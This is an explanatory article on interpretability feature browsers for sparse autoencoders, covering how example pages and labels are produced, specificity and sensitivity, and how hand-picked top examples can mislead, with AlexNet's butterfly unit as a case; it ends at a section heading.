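# Feature browsers and curated examples: how well they show what a feature in a neural network means

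## Features, activations and the step from examples to meaning

A feature browser is a website or other software for looking up the internal units of a neural network one at a time and seeing the texts or images that activate each one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, use these browsers to decide what a unit stands for. They need such tools because engineers have little control over what a network learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but it doesn't produce an explanation of what each number does. A researcher who finds a unit that responds to twenty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge will usually conclude that the unit stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. How well the examples support that conclusion depends on what "stands for" means and on what the researcher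 assumes in going from examples to meaning.

### From text to features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, and the splits can fall in odd places. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Arabic letter ث is split into two tokens, neither of which is a letter. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, which change the numbers based on the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is the model's internal state at that point.

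A neuron is one of the network's own units, and its value is one entry in such a list. A unit's activation is the number that measures how strongly it responds to a given token or, in a network that processes images, to a given image. A unit fires when its activation is above zero. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, an introduction published by Google, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) instead use "activation" for the whole output of a layer.

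Some neurons respond to one recognisable kind of input and can be named after it, but many respond to several unrelated kinds. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern of relative activation across many neurons. The directions overlap a little, but the overlap does limited harm because only a few concepts are active on any one token.

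The word "feature" has two senses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses it only for a structure in the internal state that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Others use it for any single unit, whatever the unit does. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, treats "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" as interchangeable, and calls a unit an "interpretable feature" when its values track one concept. The second sense is better for judging a page of examples, because the first assumes what the page is supposed to establish. In the second sense, a feature is a unit or direction that researchers study to see whether its activation carries one concept. Most features in today's browsers are units of a sparse autoencoder.

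A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the internal state of the first as a sum of a few features out of many. Its first part, the encoder, takes the internal state x and computes an activation for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights as long as x. The product wᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points in the direction of wᵢ. The learned number bᵢ sets how large the product must be before the feature responds, and the "max" turns everything below that bar into exactly zero. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the state from the activations:

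x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, which the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's activation; c is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all these numbers to keep two quantities small at once: the squared distance between x and x̂, and the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. The first makes the copy accurate. The second pushes most activations to zero, which is what makes the sum sparse. (Researchers usually hold every dᵢ at length one. Otherwise training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.)

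The full set of features an SAE learns is called its dictionary, and it normally has many more features than there are values in the list the SAE rewrites. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely used 4,096 features to rewrite the values of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. Later designs replace the penalty with a different rule, such as keeping only the k largest activations on each token, but they still use the encoder, the decoder and the weighted sum.

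### Why a feature has to be named after training

Neither formula refers to a concept. An ordinary image classifier has an output for "dog" because people labelled pictures of dogs and trained that output to match. An SAE is trained without labels, and its training rewards any set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, into a close copy of each input.

A feature's position in the dictionary doesn't show what it means either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that a trained SAE computes exactly the same function if its features are shuffled, as long as each encoder row moves together with its decoder column. A feature's number, such as 3,450, is therefore arbitrary. Researchers also can't carry names over from an earlier training run, because a second run from a different random start may not contain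 the same features. In the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested, two runs had only 30% of their features in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, likewise separate features that tend to reappear across runs from features that do not.

The SAE produces unlabelled directions, and someone has to work out afterwards what, if anything, each one tracks. Usually a person or a language model reads texts on which the feature fires, looks for what they share, and writes a short description, called the label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two simple examples in *DECODE*, a system for finding faulty labels. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets a label about mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets a label about typing errors. They also stress that there is no answer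 key to check the label against. There may not even be a good phrase for what a feature tracks, since Barez and colleagues define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, and people need not have a word for it.

### Three claims in one sentence

A researcher who says that a feature means some concept C, such as Arabic script or harmful requests, may be making one or more of three claims. The first, called specificity, is that C makes the feature fire, so C is present whenever the feature is active. The second, called sensitivity, is that the feature fires whenever C is present. The third is that the model uses the feature for C, so changing the activation changes the output in a way related to C. Bricken and colleagues treated these as separate claims and gathered separate evidence for each.

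The first two are conditional probabilities. Pick a token at random from a corpus, the body of text under study. Let a be the feature's activation on that token and t a threshold that the researcher chooses:

specificity(t) = P(C is present | a > t)

sensitivity(t) = P(a > t | C is present)

The vertical bar means "given that". Specificity and sensitivity can differ widely. In an invented corpus of one million tokens, 1,000 tokens involve C. The feature fires on 200 tokens, and 190 of those involve C. With t = 0, specificity is 190 out of 200, or 95%, and sensitivity is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%.

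The definition should include the threshold t because sensitivity and specificity both depend on it. Raising t never raises sensitivity, but it often raises specificity. For the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues analysed, Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, but 98% of those with an activation above 5.

Specificity also depends on how common C is. By Bayes' rule,

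specificity(t) = sensitivity(t) × P(C is present) / P(a > t)

where P(a > t), at t = 0, is the feature's activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active. Return to the invented feature and move it to a corpus in which C is ten times rarer. It still fires on 19% of the tokens that involve C and on the same tiny share of the rest, so a million tokens now give 19 correct firings and about 10 wrong ones. Specificity drops from 95% to about 66% although nothing inside the model has changed.

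Published numbers for nominally the same quantity can also differ solely because some count each token as a case and others count each passage. Suppose an Arabic letter is split across tokens and a feature fires only on the last one. Counting by token, the feature misses the first token, but counting by passage, a single firing anywhere in the passage is enough.

The terms can also be confusing because papers use them differently. Machine-learning papers usually call specificity "precision" and sensitivity "recall". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) swaps "precision" and "recall" because it treats the label as the predictor and the neuron's activation as the outcome. In medical testing, "specificity" means the true negative rate, which is the share of cases without C that test negative, as *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions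 of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) notes. For a rare concept, that rate nearly always makes a feature look better than it is. If the invented feature fired wrongly on 1,000 tokens instead of 10, its true negative rate would still be 99.9%, but only 16% of its firings would involve C.

Testing the third claim, about use, requires an intervention, because counting firings cannot settle it. Someone raises or lowers the activation by hand, which is called steering, or replaces it with another value, and observes what happens to the output. Huang and colleagues distinguish between a concept that a model encodes and one that it uses. Their example is a neuron whose label is about years. One test is whether the neuron fires on all and only the texts that mention the years its label describes. Another is to give the model the words "The year after 2023 is", swap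 in the neuron's value from a prompt about a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match.

Writers on representation make much the same distinction, between carrying information about a concept and using it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) requires that a part of a model activate on instances of the concept and that removing or altering the part disturb the concept's role in the prediction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar pair of criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one about information and one about use. Pohl and colleagues give an example from the brain, where activity can spill over from an area that tracks an apple's ripeness into a neighbouring area that has no part in the decision to eat it. A recording from the neighbouring area would carry information about ripeness even though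 the decision doesn't depend on that area.

When all the claims are true of a feature, few people would object to saying what it "means". Barez and colleagues describe a neuron for blue that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and moves the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. But a reader of a feature page has mostly seen one kind of evidence, a set of inputs on which the feature fired.

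### The argument from examples to meaning

The reader sees that the examples on the page share a pattern, C, and concludes that the feature means C. The full conclusion covers specificity, sensitivity and use, and drawing it from the observation requires six premises.

1. The features and texts shown are representative. Someone picked this feature out of thousands or millions, and some rule picked these texts out of all those on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the features in their detailed study because those were easier to analyse, and Templeton and colleagues illustrate theirs with passages from the twenty texts that activate each one most strongly. According to the premise, other features would look about as clear, and weaker firings of the same feature would show the same pattern.

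2. The pattern would survive a change of corpus. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description that makes sense "on a diverse dataset", including artificial texts written to test it. The worry behind the requirement is easiest to see in the apple example of Pohl and colleagues. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a response to redness passes for a response to ripeness until someone brings in a variety that is ripe when green.

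3. The feature fires wherever the pattern occurs. This is sensitivity, and it concerns texts that are not on the page. As Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, put it, activating examples tell a reader what a feature does and not what it fails to do. A reader who sees a dozen harmful requests and writes down "harmful requests" has assumed that the feature would fire on the others too.

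4. The description that the reader forms predicts activations on unseen text. Several phrases can fit the same twenty passages. "The Golden Gate Bridge", "San Francisco landmarks" and "famous bridges" might all do so, and yet they disagree about a passage on Alcatraz. The premise is that the reader's phrase sorts new passages correctly into those on which the feature fires and those on which it does not. In the usual automated check, which Tian and colleagues summarise, one language model writes the description and another uses it to predict activations on new text.

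5. A unit that encodes nothing would not yield an equally convincing page. People can find a theme in many collections of twenty texts. The premise concerns a comparison with a control, a unit known to carry no learned concept, such as a direction chosen at random: put through the same procedure, it would leave the reader with no pattern, or with a visibly worse one. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that many extracted features are "illusory", and this is the premise that excludes it for the feature on the page.

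6. What activates the feature tells us what the model uses it for. The examples all concern the feature's input, and use concerns its effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues observe that training an SAE involves only the model's internal states, so that in principle its features could reflect regularities in the text that play no part in the network's work. The premise says that the feature does play a part, and that it is the part the examples suggest.

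## What a feature browser shows and how each part is made

Today's feature browsers descend from one that Anthropic published in 2023. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) credits that browser, by Bricken and colleagues, as the first tool for ranking and exploring the features of a sparse autoencoder. Every feature in 90 dictionaries had a page showing texts that activated it and its effects on the model's output. A separate view listed every feature active on each token of 25 passages, and a map placed similar features near each other.

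The page for a single feature became the common format. Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, reproduced it as open-source software called SAE Vis. The pages on Neuronpedia, a public website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, were built on that software. In late 2026, users could search more than 50 million units on Neuronpedia, including features from dictionaries trained by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and independent researchers.

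Neuronpedia works with open models, whose weights anyone can download, and its users can try a feature on their own text as well as see examples. Anthropic's 2024 browser covers Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's viewer from the same year covers GPT-4 and the much smaller GPT-2. Outsiders can't run Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 themselves, so for those models they have only the examples the companies published.

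### The text behind the page

One page on Neuronpedia shows feature 79158 from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, trained the dictionary on the internal states at layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The feature's label is "terms related to reading and textual interaction". The page also describes the text used, which was 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from SlimPajama, a corpus made up mostly of web pages.

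To make a page like this, software cuts text from the corpus into prompts, runs each prompt through the model and records the internal state at layer 17 for every token. The encoder computes the features' activations from each state. For each feature, the software ranks the passages by activation and stores some of them, along with the feature's activation on every token. The examples, the histogram and the density all come from a pass like this over the corpus.

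The pass covers 24,576 × 128 = 3,145,728 tokens. SlimPajama has 627 billion, so the software reads about one token in 200,000. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens will probably not appear in the pass, and the page for a feature devoted to it would then be empty or filled with activations on unrelated text. The text also comes from a single corpus, so if that corpus has no medical records, the page can't show how the feature behaves on them.

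The prompts are also only 128 tokens long, and the model processes each one separately. If a feature tracks something that only a long document can contain, such as a character who returns after several chapters, none of these prompts can make it fire for that reason.

### Cropped windows and highlighted tokens

A page usually shows a crop of each prompt. In SAEfarer, the browser that Kerrigan and colleagues built for models that classify text, the crop is the token with the highest activation and a few tokens on either side. Highlighting shows each token's activation. Neuronpedia shades the background more heavily where the activation is higher, while SAEfarer draws a coloured line under the token.

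Centring the crop on the peak has a cost that is easy to overlook. In a model such as Llama, the internal state at a token depends on that token and the ones before it. The right half of the crop therefore had no influence on the peak activation. It shows what came next, which is useful if the feature helps to predict the next word, but a reader searching for a common theme may find one there that has nothing to do with why the feature fired. (Centred crops also give away the position of the peak, which can distort the scoring of labels.)

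The left half of the crop can be too short to include the text that made the feature fire, which may be sixty tokens back. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that a reader who copies a snippet from the examples into SAEfarer's test box may get different activations, because the missing text contributed to the original ones. Their model uses BERT, which reads in both directions, so the missing text could be on either side.

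### Strong examples, weaker examples and density

Most browsers put the top examples first, but a feature's strongest activations can be quite different from its ordinary ones, so some tools add examples from lower in the range. A designer can divide the range into bands of equal width or into groups with equal numbers of activations. Suppose a feature's activations run from 0 to 10 and nine-tenths of them are below 2. If the page shows the same number of examples from each band or group, four bands of equal width would take three-quarters of the examples from activations above 2.5, while four groups of equal size would take at least three-quarters from activations below 2. Kim and colleagues use groups of equal size in DECODE, with five examples from each of four groups.

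Kerrigan and colleagues show how much the choice of examples can matter. One feature in their news classifier has top examples about nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, it fires on text about troops going to Afghanistan and Iraq, a planned military operation and other international conflict. Another feature has top examples about the Space Shuttle, but it also fires more weakly on the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Someone who read only the top examples would label both features too narrowly.

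The activation histogram counts how often the feature fires at each strength. It shows whether the top examples come from the bulk of the feature's activity or from a thin tail.

The page also gives the feature's activation density, which is 0.060% for feature 79158. If Neuronpedia measures density on the 3,145,728 tokens above, the feature was active on about 1,900 of them. Two other features in the same dictionary have similar labels but lower densities. Feature 83636 has a density of 0.008%, or about 250 tokens, and feature 28839 is listed at 0.000%, which after rounding means at most 15 tokens. The last column of the table assumes a page of 20 examples with one active token in each.

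| Feature | Label | Density | Active tokens | Share on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79158 | terms related to reading and textual interaction | 0.060% | about 1,900 | about 1% |
| 83636 | references to reading or reading-related actions | 0.008% | about 250 | about 8% |
| 28839 | instances of the word "read." | 0.000% | 15 or fewer | all |

An example can contain several active tokens, which would raise these shares. Even if every example contained five, the page for feature 79158 would show only about 5% of its firings. Twenty examples are enough to show every firing of feature 28839 in the pass, but a description that fits 15 cases or fewer may fit them by luck.

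Browsers calculate this figure in different ways. SAEfarer counts a text as active if the feature fires on at least one token in it. If the 1,900 firings of feature 79158 all fell in different prompts, SAEfarer's method would give 7.7%, compared with Neuronpedia's density of 0.060%.

### Output tokens and similar features

Two parts of the page come from the weights of the model and the autoencoder, without any text. One is a pair of lists giving the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. A language model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which it converts into the probability that this token comes next. The weights contain a list of numbers u for each vocabulary token v, and the feature's direct effect on that token's score is

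effect of feature i on token v = uᵥ · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction from the formula for the autoencoder. The tokens with the highest results go in the "positive logits" list and those with the lowest in the "negative logits" list.

For feature 79158, the promoted tokens include "/write", "/view", "ings" and " comprehension". All of these could follow "read" or "reading", as in "read/write", "readings" and "reading comprehension", so the list fits the label and suggests what the feature might do. The suppressed tokens are fragments such as "udad" and "gether" with no visible theme. The lists for feature 28839 don't help, with promoted tokens such as "isay", "isphere" and "ylvania". A meaningless list isn't strong evidence against a feature, because the calculation treats the feature's direction as if it went straight to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than a dozen layers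 come after layer 17 and could change the feature's effect.

The other part is a list of similar features. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(i, j) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (|dᵢ| |dⱼ|)

Comparing neighbouring features can reveal a problem that no single page shows. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". A neighbouring feature fires only on "state". Each label was accurate, but the two pages together showed that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary place to divide a concept. The three reading features in the table also have unclear boundaries. Their labels are almost interchangeable, yet their densities differ by a factor of more than 100, and the labels don't explain what distinguishes them.

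### The automatic label

Most readers see the label first. It appears at the top left, according to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to its pages. Neuronpedia produces the label by showing a language model the feature's top activations and asking what the feature is about. The guide lists GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but the labels in the table came from GPT-4o mini. A language model also scores some labels out of 100, and readers can vote on a label or add their own.

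The language model's input depends on the method. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, modelled on one of Anthropic's methods, supplies 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Because a label from this method can draw on the output list as well as the examples, agreement between the label and the list isn't independent confirmation. One label, by OpenAI's o3, includes the model's working note that the promoted tokens were mostly photography terms.

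The label also depends on which language model writes it. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The passage shown beside both labels is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". "Con" fits a piece of a word in that passage, and "science/tech" fits its subject. For a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, two language models from different companies both wrote "consciousness". This agreement is mildly reassuring, though both models worked from the same sort of evidence.

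### Testing a feature on new text

The test box is where a reader can look for texts on which the feature should fire but doesn't. The reader types a sentence, a server runs it through the model and the encoder, and the page shows the activation on each token.

Neuronpedia added live testing because "maximum activating examples can be misleading", and it considers such tests crucial for checking whether a researcher has understood a feature. It demonstrated this with a GPT-2 Small feature that seemed to be about Star Wars. In a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, the feature fired on those names, as expected.

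That result supports the label only weakly, because someone who thinks a feature is about Star Wars will naturally try Star Wars names first. A sentence about real spacecraft or characters from another film would be more likely to expose a label that is too narrow or too broad. Neuronpedia called typing in text a "weak form of red teaming" (red teaming is a deliberate search for failures) and suggested that language models could help users write harder tests.

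### How researchers use these pages

No one could read every page, since 50 million pages at one minute each would take about 95 years without a break. Kim and colleagues complain that Neuronpedia's per-feature pages give little guidance on which of thousands of features to inspect for failures. SAEfarer and DECODE are both meant to provide more.

SAEfarer ranks features by how they relate to the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. For instance, a user can find which features tend to be active on technology stories that the model misclassifies as business. Kerrigan and colleagues tried it with five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each had 30 minutes to explore a dictionary of 6,144 features for a model that sorts news articles into four categories.

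The students generally found the rankings helpful, but they often wanted to see the whole article. Sometimes the snippet didn't show enough to work out the concept. Other times, a feature seemed to coincide with the model's errors, and without the full article they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the dataset had the article in the wrong category. Most also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, which Anthropic's 2023 browser showed for 25 passages. Some had trouble reproducing a feature's behaviour with their own test sentences and suspected that the dictionary itself was at fault. The pilot is useful evidence of what frustrates careful readers, but it didn't measure how often they understood a feature correctly.

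In DECODE, users judge the features and their labels directly. Kim and colleagues had three researchers, with one to three years of interpretability experience, sort 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B into five categories. A feature is "well-explained" if its labels capture the pattern in its examples. Two categories are for inadequate labels. "Missed syntax" means the label leaves out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, and "missed context" means it leaves out a shared topic or tone. The other two are for failures of the autoencoder. "Noisy activation" means the examples have no coherent pattern, and "incoherent splitting" means two features divide one concept arbitrarily, as with "sta" and "state".

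In about two hours, the three researchers gave final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features. For each researcher, a classifier trained on their judgments sorted the rest. Between 45 and 51% of features were labeled "well-explained" and 43 to 46% "noisy activation". These percentages are rough, since the classifiers made more than 99% of the assignments and weren't very accurate. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, using macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the five categories and equals 1 for a perfect match. The researchers' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' scored 0.23 to 0.29. One of the paper's authors made the final decisions for the reference set with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so it isn't an independent answer key.

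Kim and colleagues also sorted the features with an automatic rule based only on numerical measures, including the scores of the features' labels. The rule classed 58% of the noisy features as "well-explained" and only 10% as noisy, while researchers recognised 67 to 87% of them as noisy across the three sessions. A person reading the examples can apparently notice a lack of pattern that the scores do not reflect.

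The order in which people read a page may also matter. One of the three researchers looked at phrases from the automatic labels before reading the examples. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the researcher found few matches and rejected the label, but reversed the decision after looking more closely and finding phrases such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two more features. The other two researchers formed their own guess from the examples first and didn't show this tendency. Three people are too few to be sure, but the result is a reason to be wary of putting the label at the top of the page.

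### Browsers in late 2026

Feature pages now often serve as reference material for other tools. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes on one prompt. Some of the nodes in these graphs are features, and users need to find out what each one means to follow the graph.

Anthropic has since moved away from the larger project that included its first browser. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team's priorities "have shifted substantially" towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

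Some newer methods skip the page of examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model describes a single internal state in words, and another tries to rebuild the state from that description. The descriptions can include false details, such as a particular king the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right.

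Other researchers have gone back to studying the network's own neurons, using browsers to do so. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published an atlas of neurons and argued that neurons are easier to describe than researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the late layers of an early image network looked incoherent partly because of weak tools and partly because of problems in the network's design. If he is right, a poor display can lead readers to dismiss a unit that has a clear meaning.

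Software may now use these displays in place of a human reader. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for safety tasks based on their top passages, automatic descriptions and effects on the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

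## Hand-picked features and strongest examples

Premise 1 covers two choices that are easy to confuse: which features a paper shows, and which texts a page shows for each feature. Readers who see only the clearest features may overestimate how much of the dictionary makes sense, and readers who see only a feature's strongest examples may overestimate how well that feature matches its label. A paper can have either problem without the other.

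### Which features a paper shows

Templeton and colleagues open their analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet with four features, which they describe as responding to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these for their "straightforward interpretations", which made it easier for a language model to judge the examples, and they warn that the four aren't representative. Four good examples are enough for their aim at that point, which was only to demonstrate that interpretable features exist.

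Four examples give almost no evidence of how common such features are. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, meaning they fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. If only one in 10,000 of these were clear, there would still be 1,200 clear features, enough to fill a long paper with convincing examples.

The other 65% of that dictionary never fired in the sample. These dead features have no examples, so anyone who reports a share of clear features has to say whether the total includes them. If half of the live features were clear, that would be only about 17% of the whole dictionary. In the smallest dictionary, only about 2% of the features were dead.

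A random sample gives a far better idea of the typical feature, and it doesn't have to be large. If a reader judges 100 randomly chosen features and finds 60 of them clear, the true share by that reader's standard is probably between 50 and 70%. Templeton and colleagues drew random samples, but used them to compare features with neurons. Claude 3 Opus described 100 features and 100 neurons, then predicted their activations on text it hadn't seen, and did significantly better on the features. The researchers also looked at 50 of each and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

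That is good evidence that the features were clearer than the neurons on average. But this could be true even if most of the features were hard to read, so the comparison doesn't show what share of them was clear. The DECODE sessions described earlier give a very rough estimate of that share. In those sessions, three researchers and their classifiers put about half of one dictionary's features in the "well-explained" category.

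Researchers can also start with a concept and search for a feature that matches it. Templeton and colleagues looked for features active on computer code, where it is possible to say precisely what is correct. They found one that fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other bugs, but not on typing errors in English prose. Searching is a sensible way to find features worth studying, but every search ranks some feature first, even if it matches the concept poorly. A list of successful searches should therefore include the number that failed.

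One experiment in "Scaling Monosemanticity" counted how many concepts in a family had a matching feature. For each concept, the researchers took the five most active features, had Claude 3 Sonnet describe them, and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept. In the largest dictionary, they could find features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could list every borough when asked.

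The clearest units may not be the ones a network relies on most, either. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recount that Morcos and colleagues (2018) found the most selective units in their image networks weren't especially important to performance, and concluded that studying such units one at a time may be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also emphasised that networks spread information across many units.

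### Twenty examples out of ten thousand

Suppose a researcher has chosen a feature fairly and wants to know what it means. The feature fires on 10,000 tokens in the corpus, with activations from just above 0 to 10. The 300 strongest activations are all on text about one bridge, and the remaining 9,700 are on a mixture of other subjects.

| Activation | Tokens | Tokens about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
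| 8 to 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 to 8 | 240 | 240 |
| 4 to 6 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1,700 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 7,500 | 0 |

A page with the top 20 examples shows the bridge in all 20. Specificity is 100% for activations above 6, but 3% (300 out of 10,000) for all activations above 0. The label "the bridge" doesn't include a threshold, so a reader will probably take it to describe every activation.

One remedy is to sample by interval. If the page shows four examples from each row of the table, eight will be about the bridge and twelve won't, and the reader can see that the pattern stops somewhere around 6. The result of eight out of 20 isn't an estimate of specificity, because the top row gets as many examples as the bottom one despite having far fewer tokens. To get an estimate, the reader has to weight each interval by its size:

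specificity = (n₁/N) × p₁ + (n₂/N) × p₂ + … + (n₅/N) × p₅

Here N is the total number of firings, n₁ to n₅ are the numbers of firings in each of the five intervals, and p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the sampled examples from each interval that fit the label. In this case the formula gives 0.006 + 0.024 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.03, or 3%.

These intervals are bands of equal width, set as fractions of the maximum activation. Percentiles would instead give groups of equal size, and the top group would be the strongest 2,000 firings, made up of all 300 bridge tokens and 1,700 others. Four random examples from that group would have a 52% chance (0.85⁴) of including no bridge tokens, and the other groups contain none. So about half the time, a reader of 20 examples chosen this way would see no bridge and might well decide that the feature had no meaning, while a reader of the top 20 would be confident that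 it meant the bridge.

Percentiles show what usually happens when the feature fires. Fractions of the maximum show how its behaviour changes with strength, including at strengths it rarely reaches, but a single token can move every boundary. If one bridge token had an activation of 20 instead of 10, each of the five intervals would be twice as wide. The interval from 4 to 8 would contain 240 bridge tokens and 500 others, and would hide the sharp change at 6. A larger or different corpus is likely to have a different maximum, so the same feature can have different intervals on two pages.

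A random sample of all firings avoids this and is easy to interpret. If 20 randomly chosen examples all fit the label, specificity over all activations is probably at least 86%, because at 86% the chance of 20 successes in a row would be only about 5%. The same result among the top 20 examples would not support that estimate. Random sampling needs more examples to be informative about rare, strong activations. A random 1,000 of the 10,000 firings would include only about six from the top row.

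### The butterfly unit in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues found a gap in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, similar to the one in the thought experiment. They ran about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, through the network and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They then analysed the activations of 5,210 neurons in three of its hidden layers.

An earlier study, by Zhou and colleagues in 2015, had shown people the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly. If more than 75% of them contained the same object, the study called the unit an object detector. Gale and colleagues approximated this test using the ImageNet categories. Unit 1199 in a layer called fc6 passed easily, with monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images. The paper's counts for all images give a very different picture:

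| Images counted | Number | Monarchs | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 strongest | 60 | 59 | 98% | 5% |
| All with an activation above zero | 121,586 | 1,169 | 1% | 94% |

The collection had 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all. Used as a monarch detector, the unit misses 95% of the monarchs if the threshold is high, and is wrong 99% of the time if every activation counts.

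An intermediate threshold doesn't help much. Gale and colleagues looked for the one that maximised "informedness", which is sensitivity plus the true negative rate minus 1. The unit's best score was 0.82, close to the maximum of 1, yet they report that over 99% of the images above that threshold weren't monarchs. (The score implies slightly less than 99%, but the difference is small.) Informedness can still be high because monarchs are only about 0.17% of the images. When a category is this rare, the true negative rate can be high even if most images above the threshold don't belong to it.

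Another common measure compares average activations with the formula (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the average for one category and b is the average for all other images. Unit 1199 scored 0.92, which is the score it would get if its average were 24 for monarchs and 1 for everything else. But there were 580 other images for every monarch, so thousands of them could activate the unit strongly while their average stayed low. The image that activates a unit most strongly also may not belong to the category with the highest average. For a unit in an earlier layer, the strongest image was a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average was "monitor".

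Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. They also checked the units that another method, Network Dissection, had identified as the best bus detectors in three other networks. Network Dissection measures the overlap between the part of an image that activates a unit and the part that shows the object, and a unit passes if the overlap is more than 4% of the two areas combined. For each of the three units, fewer than 75% of the strongest images contained buses, so in this case someone looking at the top examples would have been less likely to call the units bus detectors than someone relying on Network Dissection.

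However, a unit that is a poor monarch detector may be good at detecting something else. Gale and colleagues think that unit 1199 responds to some unknown visual features that are more common in monarchs than in other categories. If it responds to an orange and black pattern, many of the images counted as false alarms are correct responses to that pattern. An image that activates the unit is between five and six times as likely to be a monarch as an image chosen at random, so the unit does carry some information about monarchs. Their result is strong evidence against the monarch label that the top 60 images suggest, but weaker evidence that the unit has no accurate label.

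The AlexNet result is also about ordinary neurons. Unit 1199 was active on about 17% of the images, whereas Templeton and colleagues' features were active on a tiny share of tokens. We should expect fewer weak and unrelated firings from such sparse features, though we can't estimate how many fewer from the AlexNet data.

### A bias that the top images hid

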